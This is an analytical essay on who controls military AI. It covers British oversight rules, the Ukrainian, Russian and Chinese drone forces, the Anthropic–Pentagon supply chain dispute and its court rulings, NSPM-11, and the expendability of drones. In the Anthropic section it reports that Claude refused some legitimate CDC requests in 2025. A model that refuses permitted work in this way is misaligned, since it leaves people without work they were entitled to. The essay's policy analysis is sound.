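British policy requires "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* objects that the second phrase "could mean almost anything". JSP 936 partly addresses this objection by requiring each project to record where people are involved and who is accountable in every agreed context of use, and to review this if the use changes. But it sets no minimum level of human involvement, so a project could record very little and still comply.

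The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* states that accountability for military effects can never pass to a machine. This guarantees that somebody will answer for a bad strike, though that person may have had no chance to prevent it.

### What the responsible officers are responsible for

Seventeen British defence organisations have each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They include the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force, the defence police and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. Each officer makes sure the organisation has procedures, training and a route for reporting problems upwards, and submits a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can check. When a system moves from developers to operational users, the receiving organisation's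 officer must understand and accept the risk.

The officers do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for using them in operations. The ministry describes their role as "strategic and facilitative", which is different from having the power to refuse a weapon. An officer could truthfully report that the Army's procedures were sound in a year when one of its drones hit the wrong target. In October 2025 the ministry judged its overall progress to be at a "formative stage", and a minority of the organisations reported that they were not yet using AI.

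The Ministry of Defence received little outside scrutiny in 2025. Its *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a meeting on 3 December, the panel's first since February. The ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future. The members, who included Ekelhof and a co-founder of Article 36, asked to meet more often. They wanted the ministry to give people practical ways to disagree with a machine and a way to trace the many small uses of AI that lead up to a strike. The minutes also include a warning that if staff gradually redesign legal and ethical checks around what the software needs, human oversight may become secondary without anyone having decided that it should.

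*Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars, lists British programmes for AI in warfare. The group believes it is the first such list published, though the ministry refused to give some of the details. Outsiders can therefore read the British rules closely but have little means of finding out how they were applied to a given weapon.

### Pressure to make the human optional

Some British officials were pushing to make human involvement in selecting and attacking targets optional, according to a Financial Times story by Charles Clover quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), a blog post from June. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop, but indicated that exceptional circumstances might justify letting machines choose targets.

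The ministry had been discussing a new version of its responsible AI policy since at least the December 2025 panel meeting, where officials cited the pace of technology and a more threatening world. Panel members suggested paying attention to the ethical risks of *not* using AI. JSP 936 is also due for review at least every two years, which makes November 2026 the deadline.

The United Kingdom is buying uncrewed systems faster than it is writing rules for them. In *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, issued for the launch of the Defence Investment Plan on 30 June 2026, the Government promised more than £5 billion over four years. The Navy is to get uncrewed missile platforms, and the Army is to get up to 24 autonomous armed drones by 2030 to fly beside its Apache helicopters. A new Uncrewed Systems Taskforce will develop and field equipment with industry. Allison (2026),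 in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*, reported that in September the Ministry of Defence and its maritime regulator were still working out how to classify and regulate these vessels while the Navy expanded its use of them.

Software that links sensors to weapons may matter more than any of these vehicles. The Ministry of Defence is building a "digital targeting web" to do this, and its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) lists "Assume automation; prove trust" as a design criterion. Designers must provide records that nobody can alter and explanations of what the system did. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of enemy drones approaching an island base. A ship's sensors detect the drones, and the data goes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat.

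The decision-makers can refuse but, like officers who sign a machine's target list, they need time and independent information to judge when they should. A tamper-proof record helps a later inquiry, but it cannot give them more time. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an August 2026 paper from a London defence think tank, recommends both new ways of delegating authority and strong legal and ethical safeguards. Those aims will conflict whenever the quickest way to decide leaves out senior officers.

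### Ukraine steers its crews with a price list

Ukraine was the first country to make uncrewed systems a separate branch of its armed forces. On 6 February 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the decree that began the process, and the Unmanned Systems Forces had a commander by June. The branch answers to the commander-in-chief of the armed forces, who answers to the president.

This branch commands only some of Ukraine's drone crews, because ordinary brigades and battalions have their own. The UK Government estimates that Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 drones a month and notes that designs change within weeks. No general could authorise that many flights individually, and a review like the American one would often finish after units had switched to another model.

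Ukraine has also moved buying down to units. Charities and volunteers have supplied them directly since early in the war, and the state now runs its own scheme. Units upload videos of their strikes, earn points for confirmed hits and spend the points on drones in an online market called Brave1. Ministers keep control by setting how many points each kind of hit earns. In 2025 they raised the reward for killing a Russian soldier from two points to six, which gave crews along the whole front a reason to target infantry without an order passing through the chain of command. The points system thus helps set target priorities, a task that the NATO procedure gives to a commander and a board of advisers.

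The system gives Kyiv an unusually good record of what its drones hit, but it reveals much less about autonomy, because a video of a drone striking a truck looks the same whether a pilot or software steered the last few hundred metres. The Defence Ministry clears drone models for supply to the forces, but Ukraine does not appear to have published an equivalent of senior review or JSP 936. Kyiv exercises strategic control mostly by choosing priorities and rewarding results.

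### Russia's promise of human control

Russia followed with a force of the same name, which Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced in December 2024. One of its deputy commanders said in November 2025 that the force existed. Its chain of command runs through the General Staff and the Defence Ministry to President Vladimir Putin, the supreme commander. Russian units, like Ukrainian ones, had relied heavily on volunteers for drones. The ministry has since tried to bring crews and supplies under its control, notably through Rubicon, a drone centre it set up in 2024.

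Russia officially accepts human control over autonomous weapons. But *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) quotes its position at the United Nations that the "specific forms and methods" of control should be left to each state. This would make Russia's commitment hard to break, because Russia could define human control for itself. Russian diplomats also maintained that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons belong to the future, while praising the precision of autonomous functions already in service.

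Russian conduct gives little reason to rely on such assurances. In July 2022, Russian officials described a missile attack on Vinnytsia as a high-precision strike on a meeting of Ukrainian officers, but it hit a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians. According to Bode and colleagues, observers saw only minimal Russian use of weapons with autonomous features at that stage of the war.

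In July 2026, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). The report does not establish who in Russia allowed the drone to operate autonomously. The Defence Ministry may have approved the software for general use, which would mean that top-level control worked but the people exercising it chose badly. Alternatively, a single unit may have loaded the software to get past Ukrainian jamming, which would mean there was little top-level control.

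Outsiders have struggled before to establish whether a person directed an attack. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya without human direction. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but often not which mode it was in.

### China would ban almost nothing it might want

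China's constitution gives command of the armed forces to the Central Military Commission and overall responsibility to its chairman, Xi Jinping. Since reforms that began in 2015, the commission has managed the forces as a whole, regional theatre commands have run operations, and the services have trained and equipped units. This resembles the American division between services and combatant commands. A reorganisation in April 2024 created separate forces for space, cyberspace and information networks, but none for drones. China has not made public which office under the commission would approve an autonomous weapon.

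Chinese diplomats have been more forthcoming. Unlike Russia, China supports a legal ban, but its 2018 paper to the UN talks gave the weapons in question five essential features:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- They act without human intervention or control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
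- They learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expect.

In 2022 China listed the same features as characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. It classed systems as acceptable if they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they can comply with the laws of war.

The ban would cover only weapons with all five features, a threshold that Bode and colleagues call extremely high. The 400 radar-hunting drones would fall outside it because, although they may be impossible to recall, they attack only radars and do not learn in flight. Even a drone that finds and attacks people on its own could be exempt if it had an off switch. A weapon that met the threshold would kill at random, not respond to its owner's commands and behave unexpectedly, so militaries would seem to have little reason to order one. Bode and colleagues attribute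 Chinese support for a ban mainly to fear that more advanced rivals would exploit autonomous weapons. They found no public Chinese law against developing such weapons.

Chinese military writers give a different reason for keeping people in charge. Mao wrote in 1938 that people, not things, decide wars, and writers on "intelligentised" warfare, the official term for war shaped by AI, still cite the idea. The Communist Party also insists on absolute leadership of the army, which is hard to reconcile with handing decisions to a machine or a junior officer. Yet the army's press has long complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, grasp their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Leaders who distrust their officers' judgement may find decision software attractive. The insistence on human command in these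 writings therefore reflects concern about loyalty and competence at least as much as concern about restraint in killing.

China's practice is harder to assess than Russia's or Ukraine's because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Its CH-901 and WS-43 loitering munitions can reportedly fly autonomously and find targets, but these capabilities do not show what a theatre commander would permit.

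### Does practice set the norm?

Bode and colleagues argue that when states fail to agree on law, their pattern of building and using weapons settles the norm, meaning the understanding of what is appropriate. Their best evidence comes from air defence. As designers automated more of the work, operators ended up with a small but complicated role, often little more than a time-limited veto. Many could not properly follow how the system reached its result, see enough of the situation to judge it, or examine the result before acting. This limited human control became normal as one system after another entered service, without any government announcing that it was enough.

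The argument explains much about Britain. In August 2026 the government signed an agreement that gives it access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. A model trained on one army's strikes learns what that army treated as a target, so British models may well adopt some Ukrainian targeting practices. The British debate over optional human approval also followed rapid advances in drone warfare, and was not prompted by a treaty or court ruling.

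Bode and colleagues describe reduced human control in air defence as an emerging norm that nobody has publicly expressed. But if researchers infer the norm from practice, no observation could count against the claim that practice sets the norm. A fair test needs separate evidence of what people find acceptable, such as changes in written rules or the reaction when someone reduces human control further than before.

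The record is mixed by that test. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities did not make such attacks acceptable, and Bode and colleagues observe that Russia became more isolated in the UN talks after the invasion. Cole and Wilkinson cite the three deaths of July 2026 as one of the grave consequences of rapid adoption and call for mandatory testing and more openness, as people do when they still regard conduct as wrong. China's case also fits the theory poorly, because its diplomats wrote their narrow definition in 2018, years before the drone war in Ukraine, and left room for weapons China had not yet used.

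Shared causes also explain part of the pattern. Jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, so every army facing a competent enemy has a reason to let the drone finish the attack alone, regardless of the army's views on whether this is appropriate. Two armies may therefore adopt the same practice without either having persuaded the other.

Practice therefore seems to influence what armies buy more than what they are willing to defend in public. The revision of British policy could show whether public positions follow purchases, because the ministry has to put its standard in writing. If the new text permits strikes without human approval and gives Ukraine as the reason, that would support the theory.

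## Who owns the AI in a weapon, and can its maker restrict it or switch it off?

The company that makes an AI system usually keeps ownership of it and sells the military a licence. The licence can forbid particular uses, and the company may also have some control over the system through its training, its updates or the computers it runs on. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove such limits from its contracts. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop two of them, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from its systems and contracts. A federal court in California struck down one version of that decision in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September. In late November, Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending.

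### What a licence leaves with the maker

The small NATO country from the earlier examples owns its 400 drones but only licenses their software. American defence contracts generally give the government broad rights in software it paid to develop and narrower rights where the company shared the cost. For products already on the market, the government normally gets the maker's commercial licence unless they negotiate other terms. Companies developed the leading AI models mostly with private money, so a defence ministry that wants one starts negotiating from the company's terms.

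| Source of power | What the maker can do | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Forbid some uses, then sue or end the contract | The maker often cannot see how the military uses the product |
| Training | Build refusals into the model before delivery | The buyer can test for them or order a special version |
| Updates | Change how the next version behaves, or stop supplying fixes | The buyer can keep the old version for a while |
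| Hosting | Suspend the service | The buyer can run the software on its own computers |
| Source code and technical data | Withhold what others need to repair or change the system | The buyer can insist on these rights before signing |

A company that hosts a service can cut it off in minutes, while the effect of withholding updates builds up over weeks or months. Suppose the enemy starts switching to a radar that is missing from the drones' target library, which only the maker can edit. If the maker doesn't add the radar, the drones will still launch on command, but the fleet will become much less useful because it will find fewer and fewer targets.

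This problem is older than AI. The United States bought the F-35 fighter without securing all the technical data it needed to maintain the aircraft, and it has relied on the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, ever since. A government can get the rights to such data fairly cheaply while several companies are competing for a contract, but the price goes up once it has chosen one and trained its forces on the product.

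### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's experience with Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, shows how much power hosting gives a provider. SpaceX activated the service there soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian forces came to depend on it for communications and drone operations. Their terminals work only with the satellites, which SpaceX owns and runs.

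In 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, and the drones lost their Starlink connection. Elon Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it, because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Cutting off a service that soldiers already rely on is morally worse than declining to extend it, but in both versions a private citizen decided whether a country at war could attack an enemy fleet.

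SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. Later that year the Pentagon began paying for Ukrainian service under its own contract, so SpaceX now had to answer to a powerful customer. SpaceX's ability to switch terminals off has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 the company and the Ukrainian government blocked unauthorised Russian use of Starlink by restricting service to approved terminals.

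For most countries, the maker's home government is a second source of risk. In March 2025, for example, the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been supplying. A European army that licenses American AI depends on both the company and the US government, and a favourable contract protects it only against restrictions imposed by the company.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

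American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

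In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic argued for the surveillance restriction on the grounds that AI made things possible that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote the existing law.

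"Lawful" is broad enough to include some autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 permits them under certain conditions. Accepting the clause would have let the Pentagon decide what Claude could do in a weapon, under rules the Pentagon could change.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

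Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March his under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about draft contract language, writing that "we are very close here".

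### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael had written the four-page memo behind the designation, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In the California case, the government produced no evidence of how Anthropic could do that. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it hands over a finished model and then cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it to do. A new version has to replace the old one completely, after the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it have tested it. The ban on autonomous warfare was therefore only a promise in a contract, and Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken it.

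The memo also claimed that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. This was an offer to relax a rule during negotiations, though any commander would find the requirement to call alarming. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in the chain of decisions.

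Another dispute arose after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as the software company Palantir and the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job.

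Training is the only clear way Anthropic could affect a mission, because it trained Claude to refuse some requests. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work without anyone intending it to, and that tailored versions exist partly to prevent such refusals.

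### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a Pentagon procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
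| Broadest act covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the decision | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

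Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function or use. The majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" their ordinary dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that "manipulate" then means little more than to arrange or control skilfully, and "deny" means to decline to allow. Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense by training it to refuse certain tasks, and the majority thought the company's good intentions were irrelevant.

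The majority also considered the lack of a kill switch. It reasoned that even if Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model, the company would shape every future version, and the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". It said Hegseth could break with the company entirely and did not have to examine each contractor's possible uses of Claude to find a milder remedy. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

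Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because the word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

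The change from "an adversary" in the older law to "any person" in the newer one favours the majority, because it suggests Congress wanted to cover more than hostile powers. But the change widens only who can pose a risk. It doesn't settle what they have to do to pose one, and on that question the dissent is more convincing. Every software maker skilfully arranges how its product works, and most licences decline to allow something. If that is enough to pose a risk, the definition covers almost the whole industry, and only the secretary's judgement separates a risky supplier from an ordinary one. CCIA, a technology trade association, makes a similar complaint, though it has an obvious interest and supported Anthropic in court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the reliance on a dictionary and argues that Congress's own words point to a narrower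 set of threats.

The majority's point about updates is stronger than its reading of the verb. An army cannot keep using a 2026 model for long when its enemies have newer ones, so whoever trains the next version has real influence. But so does every company that trains AI models, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings users cannot inspect. The only remaining difference was trust, and the government said it could not trust Anthropic partly because of what the company had said in the press.

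The judges had strong evidence on both sides of the free speech question. According to the majority's timeline, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon still gave it the 2025 agreement and sought more business with it, and acted only when negotiations collapsed. This is good evidence that the refusal triggered the decision. But Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one factor that increased the risk, and the orders of 27 February went far beyond ending a contract. The refusal may have prompted the government to act, with Anthropic's criticism perhaps part of why it acted so harshly. Henderson did not reach this question because the judge had already concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion.

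### What remains in force

The two rulings left a narrower ban than the one announced in February. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Judge Lin blocked the ban for other federal agencies and the order barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, and held that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no sign of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases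 since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear the case without reversing the panel. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November, and there appears to have been no settlement.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a fairly limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. This balance will tend to favour the government in any war, so a company that objects to a wartime use can expect to be excluded for months even if it eventually wins.

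### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

On 5 June 2026, while the case was before the courts, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09. It says national security agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their people depend on for missions. It also says nobody outside the government may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can achieve this "through contractual clauses or other means".

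This rule would apply beyond Anthropic's case. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can always turn them off, even if its contract forbids it. Read literally, the rule pushes agencies to run important models on government computers, or at least on computers the maker does not control. However, it applies only to AI systems, so it would not cover a repeat of the Starlink episode in which the drones had working AI on board but lost their satellite link.

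It is less clear whether the rule forbids usage limits. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* distinguishes who controls a deployed system from what the system may lawfully do, and finds that the clause settles who controls it. The California record shows that a contractual ban on autonomous warfare creates no technical barrier to it. But if agencies read "prevent use" as broadly as the D.C. Circuit read "deny", they could treat the ban itself as a violation. It is also unclear whether the rule covers refusals trained into a model, because the maker adds them before delivery and the government may knowingly accept the model with them.

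Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, including when those companies work as subcontractors. One refusal does not seem to be a pattern, but the memorandum sets no threshold. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include operational needs and testing. They must report each exception in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days, and cannot delegate this. Exceptions will probably matter a great deal, because the government may need the best model from a company it has quarrelled with. Even after the March designation, officials were discussing cybersecurity work with Anthropic using Mythos, its newer model.

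NSPM-11 also aims to reduce dependence on any one company. It gave agencies until early October to update their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors, and it allows them to adapt open-source models or develop their own. Reducing this dependence is probably the best protection in the memorandum. If the small NATO country has two interchangeable recognition programs for its drones, either maker can refuse a use without grounding the fleet. But models are rarely interchangeable in practice because each behaves differently, so the armed forces have to test the replacement and train people on it before they need it.

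NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties and for avoiding unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias. It also requires AI systems to operate within the law. But like most presidential memoranda, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The criticism has some force, because the memorandum gives agencies a specific penalty to use against suppliers that break its policy but no comparable one for commanders.

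### What other AI companies accepted

Anthropic's competitors took a different approach. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February 2026. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. The press reported in April that Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose.

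OpenAI said it had kept its own limits, including one on autonomous weapons. Its published wording barred its AI from independently directing such weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That ties the limit to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each strike. If the Pentagon relaxes its policy, the limit may loosen too. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the Pentagon's rules changed.

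OpenAI also planned to run its models in the cloud with its own safety software. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. But the arrangement might give OpenAI more practical power than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov, because a company that runs the safety software can block requests. That ability is also hard to reconcile with the rule in NSPM-11 against suppliers that can prevent use. Agencies may have to either move such systems onto their own computers or grant exceptions.

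### Who should decide?

The government's argument starts from accountability to voters, who can remove a president, and to Congress, which can pass laws, cut budgets and question a defense secretary under oath. Nobody outside a company can vote out its chief executive, and the company can change its terms whenever it likes. If five suppliers each added their own list of forbidden missions, a commander would have to plan a campaign around five sets of private rules, perhaps without knowing how each would apply in an unforeseen situation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. Uncertainty alone can do damage, because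 an officer who suspects that the software may fail to carry out an order in battle will plan for that possibility.

Anthropic conceded much of this, saying that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its defence is that makers know how their products fail. An engineer who believes a bridge will collapse under a tank should not certify it for tanks just because the army has lawful authority to cross rivers. If Claude mistakes a school bus for a missile truck, the elected government will have made the decision, but the people on the bus will still die. A seller also has its own moral responsibility for what it knowingly helps to do, and the law may be slow to forbid new kinds of harm. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer said at the hearing in May that a department unhappy with the model could simply not buy it, according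 to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

These positions are largely compatible because they apply at different times. The government's case is very strong once forces depend on a system. A maker that could disable a drone in flight, or demand a phone call before an urgent strike, would share command of the armed forces without answering to voters. The maker's case is strongest before the sale, when the government can still go elsewhere and a refusal means a delay and perhaps a somewhat worse system. Musk's decision about Crimea was close to the first situation, because the operation was already under way. Anthropic's refusal was closer to the second, although Claude was already in use and replacing it would take months.

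Whether the government may do more than decline to buy from a company remains in dispute. A government that does not trust a company's product has a fairly natural reason to exclude the company from its own systems. Forbidding every contractor to trade with the company, as Hegseth first tried to do, punishes it for refusing and warns other companies not to refuse. This makes suppliers more obedient, but the government also hears less from the engineers best placed to say that a weapon is not ready.

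Anthropic's two objections should also be judged differently. Its claim that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous warfare can be tested, and the company should drop it if realistic trials show otherwise. Its objection to mass surveillance is partly a matter of principle and would remain however much the model improved. Congress could remove much of the need for both objections by passing laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons that narrow what "any lawful use" permits. A company could then accept that clause without having to trust the current secretary's policy.

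### When the Pentagon owns part of the supplier

The government can also gain influence over a supplier by buying shares in it. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets of the kind used in drone motors and missiles. The deal was set to make the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $1 billion investment in the defence contractor L3Harris's missile business, which makes rocket motors.

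Governments usually make these deals to secure supply. Private investors may be unwilling to build a magnet factory that Chinese competitors could undercut, and a government shareholding can keep it open. A shareholding does not give the government ownership of a company's software, and would not by itself give the small NATO country the right to edit its drones' target library. But a large shareholder can influence managers, and a company that depends on the Pentagon for both sales and capital would find it hard to insist on limits like Anthropic's. The Pentagon could then get the terms it wants without a public designation or a court case.

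Owning shares in some suppliers also gives the buyer a reason to favour them. If the Pentagon owned part of a drone maker, a failed test or a refused approval would reduce the value of its own investment, and rival companies could reasonably wonder whether their drones would be tested fairly. The Senate has proposed limits on the Pentagon's stakes, but as of early December 2026 these were not law. A cap on the size of each stake would reduce the money at risk but leave the conflict of interest in place. Separating the officials who manage the shares from those who test, approve and buy the weapons would help more, as would publishing any rights the investment gives the Pentagon over how the company is managed.

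## Are autonomous systems treated as expendable?

Armed forces treat some autonomous systems as expendable and guard others almost as carefully as crewed ships. The cheapest attack drones cost about $2,000 and destroy themselves on every successful mission. The US Navy's largest uncrewed submarine costs more than $100 million, and nobody plans to lose one. Governments can more easily risk a machine without a crew, but someone still has to decide that its loss is acceptable. That decision affects who can buy the machine, whether anyone investigates when it disappears, and how many replacements the country needs.

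### From a $2,000 drone to a $120 million submarine

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* (2025) distinguishes "attritable" drones, whose loss is acceptable, from "consumable" drones, whose loss is intended. Officials often use the two terms interchangeably.

| Degree | Current example | Approximate unit cost | What the owner expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumable, short range | Archer, a small attack drone | $2,100 | Every successful attack destroys it |
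| Consumable, long range | LUCAS, a larger attack drone | $35,000 | Every successful attack destroys it |
| Attritable | Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet | $20–30 million | It usually returns, and the force can absorb some losses |
| Too costly to lose | Orca, an uncrewed submarine | $124 million | It returns |

The Archer is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which its operator flies using live video from its camera. The Marine Corps paid $17 million for about 8,000 of them, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. LUCAS flies much further, and the first American squadron to use it deployed to the Middle East in December 2025. The Air Force wants 500 of its uncrewed jets by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The price in the table is an early target. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary until January 2025,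 expected each jet to cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35 fighter. The Orca figure comes from a 2022 Government Accountability Office audit, which put the cost of five at about $621 million.

The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed surveillance drone steered by a crew on the ground, doesn't fit any row neatly. It costs about $30 million (Udinmwen (2026), in *America's next combat drone could trade premium price tags*), which is a lot for an expendable aircraft. But the Air Force lost dozens of them in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. A congressional count in May, based on public sources, listed 42 American aircraft lost or damaged, including 25 drones (Scanlon (2026), in *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged*). By October the count had reached 81 aircraft of all kinds, worth between $1.9 billion and $3.3 billion (Lendon (2026),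 in *US has lost or sustained damage to 81 aircraft*).

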